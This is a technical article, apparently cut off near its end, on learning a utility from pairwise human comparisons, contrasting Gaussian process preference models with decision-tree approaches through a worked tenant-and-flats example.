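# Learning a Utility from Pairwise Human Comparisons: Decision Trees and Gaussian Processes

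## Learning a utility from comparisons

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two options someone preferred. From these, a model usually estimates a utility, a number for each option that is higher the more likely the person is to choose it. The approach dates back to work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and is now used in film recommendation, product design and the training of language models. When a person can answer only a few dozen questions, the standard model is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar options have similar utilities. An alternative is the decision tree, which sorts the options into groups by yes-or-no tests and gives every option in a group the same utility. Both models make the same assumption about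 how a hidden utility produces a choice.

### Why people compare and do not score

People's comparisons tend to be steadier than their numerical ratings, though asking for a number would seem simpler. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that numbers are an unnatural way to express a preference, and that the number a person gives may shift with mood or even the weather.

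Direct comparisons can be more accurate than comparisons derived from scores, even though scores might seem to contain more information because subtracting one from another gives a comparison. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of seven tasks, such as judging the areas of circles or the ages of people in photographs. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons. The direct comparisons contained fewer errors in six of the seven tasks (6% against 17% for the circles). They contained slightly more in the seventh, rating advertising tag-lines, where "error" could only mean disagreement among workers. In every task, scoring took the median worker longer, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3. People do not seem to compare two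 things by scoring each one first.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) also held the judges fixed by having the same fifteen experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Agreement among the experts, on a measure that equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which would by itself make a ranking more stable, but agreement was still higher for comparisons in controls that equalised the number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that raters of image captions also agreed more when comparing, and that comparing was faster.

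Ratings still have some uses. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that a few thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes show roughly how good an item is, whereas comparing what turn out to be the two worst items gives little information about which are the best. They expect ratings to help most early on, and comparisons later, when the task is to separate close contenders.

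### Latent utility: a tenant and four flats

A latent utility is an unobserved number u(x) assigned to each option x. Assuming that one exists restricts what a person's preferences can be. For a finite set of options, a utility can represent a person's strict preferences exactly when those preferences are asymmetric and negatively transitive (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*). Asymmetry means that the person never prefers x to y and also y to x. Negative transitivity means that if the person does not prefer x to z, and does not prefer z to y, then they do not prefer x to y.

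A tenant is choosing among flats that differ in monthly rent and in whether the landlord allows pets. The tenant's utility for a flat is 0, plus 1 if the rent is at most 1,000, plus 1 if the landlord allows pets.

| Flat | Rent | Pets | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | yes | 2 |
| B | 900 | no | 1 |
| C | 1,200 | yes | 1 |
| D | 1,200 | no | 0 |

This tenant cares only whether the rent exceeds the threshold of 1,000. A rent of 600 is no better than one of 1,000, but a rent of 1,001 is worse by one unit of utility.

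A perfectly consistent tenant would choose A over B every time. Real people waver, and random utility models allow for this by supposing that the tenant acts on u(x) plus some noise, drawn afresh at each choice. Thurstone's model gives the noise a normal distribution. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. Statisticians call this rule the probit likelihood. With σ set to 1, the tenant chooses B over D (a difference of 1) with probability 0.84, and A over D (a difference of 2) with probability 0.98. Between B and C the tenant tosses a coin.

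The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

This corresponds to noise with a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal but is skewed. Utility differences of 1 and 2 now give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. The two models differ mostly in the scale of the utilities. Multiplying the utilities by 1.7 makes the logistic probabilities 0.85 and 0.97, close to the probit values. The choice makes little practical difference and is usually made for convenience. The normal curve works well with Gaussian processes, and the logistic curve is customary in work on language models.

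### Rankings, and the pairs inside them

A tenant may also rank several flats at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices from the top: the tenant picks the best flat on offer, sets it aside, and picks again from the rest. At each step the probability of picking x is exp(u(x)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the flats still on offer. For the ranking A, B, D this gives

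P(A, then B, then D) = e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

The formula reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two options (Han and Xu, 2023, *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*). The formula also assumes Luce's choice axiom, which states that the presence of other options does not affect the choice of one option over another.

Many methods accept only pairs, so practitioners break each ranking into pairs. The top item beats n − 1 others, the next beats n − 2, and so on, which makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the example of the ranking b, a, c, d, which yields six pairs. These pairs are not independent evidence, because once b beats a and a beats c, the pair "b over c" adds no information. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64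 ways, but four items have only 24 rankings. For flats A, B and D, three independent Bradley–Terry comparisons would form a cycle about 13% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking. Errors also spread across pairs. If a tenant misreads the rent of one flat and ranks it in the wrong place, this can make up to n − 1 pairs wrong.

How much harm this does depends on the data. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain that weighting all pairs equally can give inconsistent estimates when people supply only partial orders, meaning that the error stays above zero however many answers are collected. Complete rankings meet the condition for consistency. Even then, Han and Xu find a trade-off between statistical efficiency and ease of computation, and a model that treats one ranking as six independent answers will understate its uncertainty. This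 is a serious fault when data are scarce, because the uncertainty often determines which question to ask next.

Zintgraf and colleagues avoided the redundancy by giving their model only the n − 1 pairs of neighbours in each ranking. Under Plackett–Luce, this would violate the condition that Khetan and Oh describe, which requires an item paired with one lower item to be paired with all of them. The condition does not strictly apply here, because Zintgraf and colleagues assumed normal noise. In their simulations, ranking led to better options than pairwise questions did. In a study with 50 human responses, the two did about equally well. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in a minute but completed only 8 to 10 rankings, yet they most often chose ranking as their favourite format.

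### What comparisons leave undetermined

Thurstone and Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between utilities, so adding 100 to the utility of every flat leaves every probability unchanged. The zero point of utility is therefore arbitrary, and no number of comparisons can determine it. It is usually set by convention. Shah and colleagues, for example, require the utilities to sum to zero, which would turn the tenant's 2, 1, 1 and 0 into 1, 0, 0 and −1.

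Even with the convention, comparisons do not show whether an option is good. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a comparison of methods for evaluating computer-generated gestures, warns that if one system is poor and another is very poor, the poor one can win most comparisons. Likewise, the tenant may prefer B to D but still not agree to live in B. Settling this requires an outside reference. Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on as fixed points on a scale from 1 to 5. Without these fixed points, the average gap between the scores from two estimation methods rose from 0.157 to 0.282.

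The spacing between utilities is meaningful only because the tenant's choices are noisy. If the tenant never wavered, only the order would count, and utilities of 0, 1 and 50 would fit the choices as well as 0, 1 and 2. A tenant who picks B over D 84% of the time and A over D 98% of the time has, by the probit formula, utility differences of 1 and 2 in units of σ. Doubling all the utilities and σ changes nothing observable, which is why Benavoli and Azzimonti estimate the ratio u/σ. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone whether one tenant cares more about pets than another, because the tenant with the more lopsided choices may care more or may simply choose more carefully.

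Even differences in utility can be learned only if the right pairs are compared. Suppose a letting agency compares A only with C, and B only with D. Each pair differs in rent but not on pets, so the answers can show what a low rent is worth but nothing about pets. Shah and colleagues therefore assume a connected comparison graph, in which a chain of comparisons leads from any option to any other.

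### Finding the best option, and regret

A landlord deciding whether to allow pets needs a utility that is accurate everywhere, because the landlord wants to know what pets are worth to tenants across the whole market. A tenant looking for one flat needs accuracy only among the flats they would like most, and it matters little if a model confuses two flats they would never take. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that pursuing the first aim also helps with the second, because a better picture of the whole utility helps an algorithm choose promising flats to ask about.

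The standard measure for the tenant's problem is regret:

regret = (utility of the best option) − (utility of the recommended option)

If all four flats are available, recommending A gives a regret of 0, recommending B or C a regret of 1, and recommending D a regret of 2. Regret does not depend on the utility's arbitrary zero point, but it does depend on its scale. Goldberger and Rudi use a version of regret for selecting the best few items, which they call expected opportunity cost. They contrast it with the probability of selecting exactly the right set, which treats a slightly worse set the same as a much worse one. Computing regret requires knowing the true utility, so researchers mostly report it for simulated people. Zintgraf and colleagues got round this for their human participants by describing an invented job-seeker's tastes in words and asking everyone to choose on that person's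 behalf.

How the comparisons are collected also matters. A fixed dataset, such as a record of a tenant's past choices, is complete before learning starts. Covering every pair soon takes too many comparisons. 50 flats make 1,225 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues, with 50 paintings in each category, settled for 612. Alternatively, an algorithm can choose each question based on earlier answers. If A has beaten B and B has beaten D, an algorithm looking for the best flat has little reason to ask about A and D. In one common scheme, the winner of each comparison is next compared with a new option.

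### When no single utility fits

Suppose that a person usually prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No utility can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x). Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, include such cycles among the patterns that a single score cannot capture. Noise alone will produce some cycles in a small set of answers, so a cycle rules out a utility only if it persists in the underlying probabilities.

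The Bradley–Terry model also rules out some preferences that contain no cycles, because it requires odds to multiply along a chain. If x beats y at 2 to 1 and y beats z at 2 to 1, then x must beat z at 4 to 1. Someone who matches the first two odds but prefers x to z at only 3 to 2 still ranks x above y and y above z, yet no Bradley–Terry utility reproduces all three odds.

Disagreement among raters can create a cycle in their pooled preferences even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three tenants rank flats X, Y and Z from best to worst as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Fitting one utility to their pooled answers treats the tenants as one person, but none of them holds all three majority preferences.

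*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that Bradley–Terry ranks options by their Borda score, the average probability of beating a randomly drawn rival, when data are unlimited and each option has its own unconstrained score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for raters who differ in ways the data do not record. Suppose that six out of ten tenants rank three flats X, Y, Z and the other four rank them Y, Z, X. Against the other two flats, X wins 60% of the time on average, Y wins 70% and Z wins 20%. The fitted utility therefore puts Y first, although a majority prefers X. If the agency withdraws Z, which nobody ranks first, the fitted utility puts X first.

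Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. This divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. If some utility gives the true probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model, training with enough data recovers them. Otherwise, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, which depends on how often each pair was compared. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the three tenants' cycle yields equal utilities and a prediction of 0.5 for every pair. If the agency almost never compares Z with X, the fit ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and it predicts that X beats Z about 80% of the time, although the true figure is 33%.

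More data does not solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on synthetic comparisons, increasing the number from 128 to 131,072. When the Bradley–Terry assumption held, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028. When they deliberately violated the assumption, the fitted scores still converged to the best available approximation, but the error in the probabilities fell only from 0.102 to 0.066.

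## The case for Gaussian processes

A person who answers thirty questions about flats compares at most sixty of them, and a city may have thousands on offer. Advocates of Gaussian processes conclude that a model must use each answer to learn about similar flats, and must measure the uncertainty of every estimate to distinguish well-supported recommendations from guesses. A Gaussian process does both. Benavoli and Azzimonti add that it needs no formula for the utility and has few adjustable parameters, so it can be trained on small datasets.

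They illustrate this with an invented person, Alice, whose utility for home temperature has three peaks, one each for exercise, work and relaxation. After 19 simulated answers, the model's estimate of how much Alice preferred 20 °C to 18 °C still ranged from negative to positive. After 40 answers, the model gave a probability close to 1 that she preferred 20 °C, although neither set of questions included that pair.

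Chu and Ghahramani (2005) introduced the method in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Most earlier algorithms treated each comparison as a separate example for a classifier. Chu and Ghahramani instead treated the options' utilities as unknowns and inferred them from the comparisons.

### The prior and its kernel

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the utilities of any finite set of options are jointly normal. Before any answers arrive, every utility has a mean of zero, so no option is expected to be better than another. All the other assumptions are in the kernel k(x, y), which gives the covariance between the utilities of x and y. For n options, these covariances form an n × n matrix K.

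The usual choice is the radial basis function kernel, also known as the squared-exponential or Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = s² exp(−r²/2), where r² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²

Here s² is the prior variance of each utility, and ℓᵢ is the lengthscale of attribute i, so r is a distance measured in lengthscales. If the lengthscale for rent is 300, flats that rent for 900 and 1,200 but are otherwise alike are one lengthscale apart, and their utilities have a correlation of 0.61. If their rents differ by 600, the correlation is 0.14. Because each attribute has its own lengthscale, fitting the model can reduce the influence of irrelevant attributes. As ℓᵢ grows, the effect of attribute i on r shrinks toward zero. Statisticians call this automatic relevance determination.

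The Matérn kernels are a family of alternatives that allow rougher utilities. The number in each name controls the smoothness.

| Kernel | Correlation at distance r | Times the utility can be differentiated | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function | exp(−r²/2) | any number | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Matérn 5/2 | (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r) | 2 | 0.992 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
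| Matérn 3/2 | (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r) | 1 | 0.987 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Matérn 1/2 | exp(−r) | 0 | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The four kernels are almost the same at a distance of two lengthscales and differ most for close neighbours. With s² = 1, two flats a tenth of a lengthscale apart typically differ in utility by about 0.10 under the radial basis function and by 0.44 under Matérn 1/2. All four kernels give continuous utilities, so none can exactly reproduce a tenant's sudden loss of interest just above 1,000.

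### From answers to predictions

The answers enter through the probit likelihood. Chu and Ghahramani multiply the probabilities of all m answers together, which assumes that the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the next. Bayes' rule then combines this product with the prior to give the posterior, the distribution of the utilities given the answers. Its peak is the vector of utilities u that minimises

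S(u) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u

where zₖ is the winner's utility minus the loser's in comparison k, divided by σ. The first term is large when the utilities make the observed answers improbable. The second penalises utilities that the prior considers unlikely, such as very different values for very similar flats. Without the second term, a tenant who never contradicted themselves would have no best-fitting utilities, because stretching the values further apart would always improve the fit. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so a standard routine such as Newton's method can find its minimum without getting stuck at a false one.

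At the minimum, the fitted utilities are û = Kβ, where β has one entry per option. Each comparison adds φ(z)/(σΦ(z)) to the winner's entry and subtracts the same amount from the loser's, where φ is the standard normal density. Surprising answers therefore have more influence. With σ = 1, an answer that strongly agrees with the fitted utilities (z = 2) contributes 0.06, and one that strongly disagrees with them (z = −2) contributes 2.4.

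The peak alone gives no measure of uncertainty. The Laplace approximation supplies one by replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has its centre at û and the covariance matrix

(K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹

where Λ contains the second derivatives of the first term of S at the peak. The more sharply the answers distinguish between nearby values of the utilities, the larger Λ is and the smaller the remaining variance.

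For a flat x that the tenant has never seen, the estimated utility is μ(x) = k(x)ᵀβ, where k(x) lists the flat's covariances with the flats already compared. The posterior covariance between two unseen flats x and y is

k(x, y) − k(x)ᵀ (I + ΛK)⁻¹ Λ k(y)

and the predicted probability that the tenant chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ² + v))

where v is the posterior variance of the difference between the two utilities. A large v pulls the probability towards 0.5, so the model makes cautious predictions where it has little evidence.

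### One answer worked by hand

Suppose the tenant compares flat B (900, no pets) with flat D (1,200, no pets) and chooses B. Set s² and σ to 1, and let ρ be the prior correlation between the two utilities. The single answer contributes φ(d)/Φ(d) to B's entry in β and minus that amount to D's, where d is the fitted difference between them. Multiplying by K gives B a utility of (1 − ρ)φ(d)/Φ(d) and D the negative of this, so

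d = 2(1 − ρ) φ(d)/Φ(d)

Because d appears on both sides of the equation, we find it by trial and error. With a lengthscale of 300, ρ is 0.61, and substituting d = 0.43 into the right-hand side gives 0.78 × 0.364/0.666 ≈ 0.43, so the solution is about 0.43. If the lengthscale is so short that the flats are uncorrelated, the solution is about 0.77.

| After the tenant chooses B over D | ρ = 0.61 | ρ = 0 |
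|---|---|---|
| Fitted difference between B and D | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Variance of that difference, before and after the answer | 0.78, 0.55 | 2, 1.06 |
| Probability of choosing B over D if asked again | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Probability of choosing a flat at 800 over one at 1,300, neither allowing pets | 0.66 | 0.50 |

When the flats' utilities are correlated under the prior, they are likely to be close, so one noisy answer moves them less far apart. But the answer also changes the predictions for flats that the tenant was never asked about. The model gives the flat at 800 a better than even chance of being preferred to the one at 1,300. This chance is slightly higher than the one it gives B over D, because the rents are further apart. When the correlation is zero, the answer gives no information about any other flat, and the tenant would have to answer questions about each one.

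This influence fades with distance. A flat at 300 gets an estimated utility of 0.07, against 0.21 for B, and its variance stays at 0.99. The high variance is appropriate, because the answer gives little information about such a flat. The low estimate is a mistake, because this tenant likes a flat at 300 exactly as much as one at 900. It is low because the estimate returns to the prior mean of zero far from the data. Anyone who knows that tenants never object to a lower rent would have to build this into the model separately, and Benavoli and Azzimonti point to extensions that do so.

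### Fitting the lengthscales

The example took the lengthscale as given. In practice, the model chooses its lengthscales, s² and σ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the answers after averaging over every utility the prior allows. The Laplace approximation gives it as

P(answers) ≈ exp(−S(û)) / √det(I + KΛ)

A single comparison gives no information about the lengthscale. Before the tenant answers, B and D are equally likely to win, so the exact marginal likelihood is 0.5 whatever the lengthscale. If the tenant also chooses the flat at 800 over the one at 1,300, the joint probability of the two answers does depend on the lengthscale. It is 0.25 with a very short lengthscale, where the answers are independent, and 0.33 with a lengthscale of 300, where the first answer makes the second more likely. If the tenant had chosen the flat at 1,300 instead, the joint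 probability with a lengthscale of 300 would have been 0.17. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore favours lengthscales under which the tenant's answers make each other more likely.

The benefit of giving each attribute its own lengthscale depends on the number of comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani tested their method on five standard datasets, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons for training and 20,000 for testing. On Boston house prices, with 13 attributes and 700 comparisons, separate lengthscales cut the error rate from 12.9% to 10.4%. On a chemical dataset with 27 attributes and only 100 comparisons, they raised it from 14.4% to 16.6%, although results varied by about two percentage points between trials. With a single shared lengthscale, the method made significantly fewer errors than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on three of the five datasets. Chu and Ghahramani derived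 the comparisons from recorded numbers such as house prices instead of asking people, so the data contained none of the inconsistency of human choices.

### Why the exact posterior is skewed

The Laplace approximation replaces a skewed posterior with a symmetric one. Before the tenant answers, the difference in utility between B and D, d, has a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Choosing B multiplies this curve by Φ(d), which is close to 0 when d is very negative and close to 1 when it is very positive. The left side of the bell shrinks while the right side hardly changes, which leaves a longer tail on the right. If the tenant never made mistakes, Φ would become a step function, and the answer would remove the left half of the bell.

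Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, derive the exact result for any number of answers. With σ = 1, the posterior density of the utilities is

p(u) = N(u; 0, K) × Φₘ(Wu; I) / Φₘ(0; I + WKWᵀ)

N is the normal density of the prior. W has one row per comparison, with 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 elsewhere. Φₘ(·; C) is the cumulative distribution function of an m-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. The posterior is a skew-normal distribution, and extending it to all possible options gives a skew Gaussian process.

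In the hand example with uncorrelated flats, the exact posterior mean of the difference after one answer is 0.92 and its variance is 1.15, whereas the Laplace approximation gives 0.77 and 1.06. The kernel spreads such errors to similar options along with the information from the answers. A lemma in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) implies that the error in the estimated utility of any other option x is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹δ, where δ is the gap between the exact posterior mean and the posterior's peak.

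Expectation propagation is a more careful approximation. It replaces each answer's likelihood with a normal curve and adjusts the curves one at a time to match the mean and variance that the true likelihood would give. The resulting posterior is still symmetric. In one test, Benavoli and colleagues generated 45 comparisons among 25 points on a wavy curve and gave every method the same kernel settings. The exact posterior was so skewed that neither the Laplace approximation nor expectation propagation matched it well. In their examples, Laplace tended to understate the uncertainty and expectation propagation to overstate it. An earlier paper by the same team, *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), also found that the Laplace estimates of utility differences were much worse than the exact ones.

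Sampling from the exact posterior keeps its skew. Each draw is the sum of a normal vector and a linear transformation of a truncated one, meaning a normal vector restricted to a region. Benavoli and colleagues draw the truncated part with a method that calculates in advance which points on an ellipse lie inside the region, so it never has to discard a draw. The same truncated draws can be reused for every new option. However, sampling gives no simple formula for the answer and still requires some approximation. The exact marginal likelihood requires an m-dimensional normal probability, which takes too much computation for large m, so Benavoli and colleagues fit the lengthscales with a lower bound on the likelihood. Benavoli and Azzimonti use the Laplace approximation for that step.

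These errors can matter in practice. Benavoli and colleagues compared the three methods on eight classification datasets, where the posterior has the same skewed form. Each method started with 10 labelled items and chose 90 more to have labelled. With the Laplace approximation, accuracy often failed to improve because the method kept choosing items it had already chosen. Sampling was the most accurate on all eight datasets and clearly ahead of expectation propagation on six. The Laplace approximation is still common, and it was the fastest of the five methods they timed. *DT-PBO* (2025), which proposes a decision tree as a rival to the Gaussian process, uses the Laplace approximation and leaves others to future research. When a Gaussian process does badly against a decision tree in such a comparison, the approximation may be part of the reason.

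### Rankings and choices from sets

The same prior can be used for other kinds of answers if the likelihood changes. Benavoli and Azzimonti model rankings of a fixed list of items under varying circumstances. For example, a person might rank brownies, fruit cake and ice cream on different days of the year. A separate Gaussian process describes how each dessert's utility changes with the date, and a Plackett–Luce or normal-noise model turns the three utilities into a probability for each ranking.

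In the normal-noise version, each item receives one draw of noise per ranking, so all the pairs in that ranking share it. This avoids wrongly treating those pairs as independent. Benavoli and Azzimonti show the harm that assuming independence can do in a simulation with 80 comparisons of home temperatures, in which each temperature kept the same noise throughout. The standard model fitted the noise as if it were real preference and clearly understated its uncertainty.

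The results on real rankings were modest. In a survey, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The Plackett–Luce version correctly predicted the order of 69% of pairs from a student's age, weekly hours of gaming and existing platforms, compared with 50% for guessing.

People may also choose several options from a set. A tenant drawing up a shortlist might keep a cheap flat that bans pets and an expensive one that allows them, and reject a third. Each of the two may be better in a different respect, so keeping both need not mean that they are equally good. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore model the person as having several utilities, each with its own Gaussian process. In their stricter model, the person rejects an option only if some chosen option beats it on every utility. In the looser one, the person keeps any option that ranks highest on at least one utility.

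A student looked at three ellipses at a time and picked those that were nearly circular or had their axes aligned with the page. The looser model, using two utilities and trained on 160 of these choices and the raw pixels of 50 small images, correctly classified 84% of ellipses as chosen or rejected. It could not identify which utility represented roundness and which represented alignment.

### Computational cost

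Fitting the model means factorising the matrix K, which takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². Chu and Ghahramani stress that n is the number of distinct options, which is usually much smaller than the number of comparisons. When they added comparisons among the same 201 documents, their method's running time hardly changed, while the support vector machine's grew roughly with the square of the number of comparisons. The exact sampler loses this advantage because its main matrix has one row per comparison. If a tenant compared every pair among 50 flats, that matrix would have 1,225 rows instead of 50.

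All of these methods can easily handle thirty questions about sixty flats. With 10,000 flats, K has 100 million entries, and factorising it takes about a trillion operations. The usual remedy is a sparse approximation, which summarises the utility by its values at a limited number of representative points, called inducing points. If the number of inducing points stays fixed, computing time grows only in proportion to the amount of data. The model can also be trained on small random batches of comparisons.

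Benavoli and Azzimonti used both techniques to learn from 2.68 million comparisons derived from 50 people's ratings of 650 films. With 800 inducing points, the Gaussian process predicted 90% of test preferences correctly, compared with 71% for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a standard recommendation method. The Gaussian process was also given personal details such as age and occupation, which the other method did not use, so the kernel may explain only part of the difference.

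### Predicting choices in practice

Part of the method's success comes from assuming a utility. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 130 comparisons of indoor climates that differed in temperature and humidity, and trained three models to predict further choices. The Gaussian process over utilities was right 95% of the time, compared with 86% for a Gaussian process that classified pairs without a utility and 85% for a small neural network. The last two models sometimes predicted cycles, which no utility can produce. A decision tree that assigns utilities cannot predict cycles either, so this result does not favour Gaussian processes over trees.

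The flexible shape of the utility also improves prediction. Benavoli and Azzimonti took 679 real choices between car, train, bus and plane for journeys between Montreal and Toronto, and treated each choice as a preference for the chosen option over each rejected one. The attributes were cost, time in the vehicle, time outside it and frequency of service. A linear utility predicted 84% of held-out choices, and a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel predicted 90%.

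The linear model gave frequency almost no weight, but the Gaussian process gave it the shortest lengthscale of the four attributes, which means small differences in frequency could matter a great deal. Cars have a frequency of 0 in these data, so frequency may have served to distinguish cars from public transport in the Gaussian process. A short lengthscale therefore does not prove that travellers care about the attribute itself.

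Sports results can also be treated as comparisons, with the winner of a match in place of the preferred option. Benavoli and Azzimonti fitted a model with Matérn 3/2 kernels to about 4,400 professional tennis matches, giving each player a skill that could vary with the date and playing surface. The model correctly predicted 71.7% of first-round winners at the 2024 Australian Open and 72.4% at that year's French Open, the same as the bookmakers in each case.

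Questions take more time and effort to answer when a person has to experience both options. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) considers how a self-driving car can learn a passenger's preferred style by having them compare two ways of driving a lap. A style consists of five weights, which set the penalties for acceleration, braking, cornering and two kinds of jerkiness. The team simulated the passenger. They recorded 22 laps by human drivers in five styles, and used one of those styles to decide which of two computed laps the passenger would prefer.

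Theiner and colleagues compared a standard Gaussian process with an informed version that began with 243 artificial comparisons derived from the other four styles. The model treated these as noisier than the passenger's own answers, so that the passenger could overrule them. In one run, the standard version took about 60 comparisons to match the regret of the informed version at its first comparison, and it settled on a worse style. The informed version also did better on average over ten trials, five for each method. The researchers report that, without such prior data, tuning more than three weights took an impractical number of comparisons.

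## The case for decision trees

The tenant with a cut-off at 1,000 can say in one sentence that they want a rent of at most 1,000 and a landlord who allows pets. Advocates of decision trees hold that many people choose this way. When options differ in a dozen respects, people simplify by applying cut-offs and sorting the options into categories, and a model of their preferences should do the same. The person can then read the model and correct it, which is hard to do with a Gaussian process that has a lengthscale of 300.

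*Explainable Preference Learning* (Leenders, Quadt and colleagues, 2025) argues for decision trees over Gaussian processes, which it describes as black boxes because they rank options without showing why one is best. Its method, DT-PBO, uses a single decision tree for preferential Bayesian optimisation, a search for a person's favourite option that uses a probabilistic model of utility to choose each new comparison.

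Leenders and colleagues fitted one such tree to a respondent's answers in a survey about breast-cancer screening. The survey asked each person to choose 18 times between two screening options that differed in attributes such as cost, travel time and sensitivity (the share of cancers that the test detects). According to the tree, this respondent preferred a sensitivity of at least 85%, especially for mammograms, and had a weaker preference for cheaper tests. The tree also showed a preference for an invitation by telephone. Leenders and colleagues suggest that the respondent could check these statements and edit the tree wherever it is wrong, although they did not try this. For a second survey, about imaginary presidential candidates, they point out that a tree exposes any dependence on a candidate's gender, race or religion, which a black-box model could hide.

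Qomariyah, Kazakov and Fajar (2020) make a similar argument for online shopping in *On The Benefit of Logic-based Approach to Learn Pairwise Comparisons*. Their program turns a buyer's comparisons of used cars into rules such as "hatchbacks are better than estates", and displays the preferred categories next to its recommendations. They expect such explanations to increase trust. Their study with 24 participants cannot show whether they do, because it compared choosing between pairs of cars with browsing an ordinary list, which does not isolate the effect of the explanation.

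### Why ordinary tree learning does not fit

An ordinary regression tree learns from options that each have a numeric score. The algorithm tries every attribute and threshold, and keeps the split that makes the scores within each group most alike. This would work well if the tenant had scored the four flats 2, 1, 1 and 0. But "A beat B" only compares two flats, and gives neither one a score that the algorithm could average within a group.

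One way round this is to treat each pair as a single example. Qomariyah and Kazakov (2017), in *Learning Binary Preference Relations*, put the attributes of both cars in one row and trained a tree to classify the row by whether the first car won. Such a tree's predictions for (A, B) and (B, A) can contradict each other, so they entered every comparison twice, once in each order. Each of 60 people had compared all 45 pairs of ten cars, which gave 90 rows per person. The tree correctly classified 75% of held-out rows, compared with 83% for a support vector machine. On a similar sushi dataset, the tree classified 81% correctly, compared with 76% for the support vector machine.

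Entering each pair in both orders encourages consistency but does not guarantee it. In one of Qomariyah and Kazakov's rules, the first car wins if both cars are sedans and the second is not a hybrid. For two non-hybrid sedans, this rule ranks each above the other. No utility can produce this pattern, because it violates asymmetry.

Another approach is to train the tree on the differences between two options. *An Interactive Decision Tree-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2023) uses such trees to stand in for a human decision-maker, so that an algorithm can compare many candidate designs after asking the person only a few questions. The algorithm did well against established methods in tests with simulated decision-makers. Leenders and colleagues object that a difference leaves out the context of the original values. The tenant prefers a flat at 900 to one at 1,050 but is indifferent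 between flats at 700 and 850. Both pairs differ by 150, so a tree that receives only the difference must predict the same preference for both.

Trees over pairs also explain only one choice at a time. A person can see why A beats B, but has to combine many such comparisons to learn which flat is best overall. These trees don't provide the uncertainty estimates that an algorithm needs to choose its next question. Leenders and colleagues note that a later version of the difference method gets these estimates from a random forest, a large collection of trees, but a whole forest is hard to interpret.

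### Trees that divide people

Some older methods build readable trees from preferences, but they divide the people who choose rather than the options. *Decision Tree and Instance-Based Learning for Label Ranking* (Cheng, Hühn and Hüllermeier, 2009) describes trees for tasks such as predicting how a student would rank mathematics, computer science and physics from the student's age and school subjects. Each leaf contains a group of students and one ranking of the three fields.

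To choose the splits, they use the Mallows model, in which rankings become less probable the further they are from a central one:

P(ranking) ∝ exp(−θD)

D is the number of pairs that the ranking puts in the opposite order from the central ranking, and θ measures agreement. With three fields and θ = 1, the central ranking has a probability of 0.49, each ranking with D = 1 has 0.18, and the complete reversal has 0.02. The algorithm fits this model to the groups on both sides of each candidate split and keeps the split with the highest average θ, weighted by group size, which favors groups of students who agree with each other.

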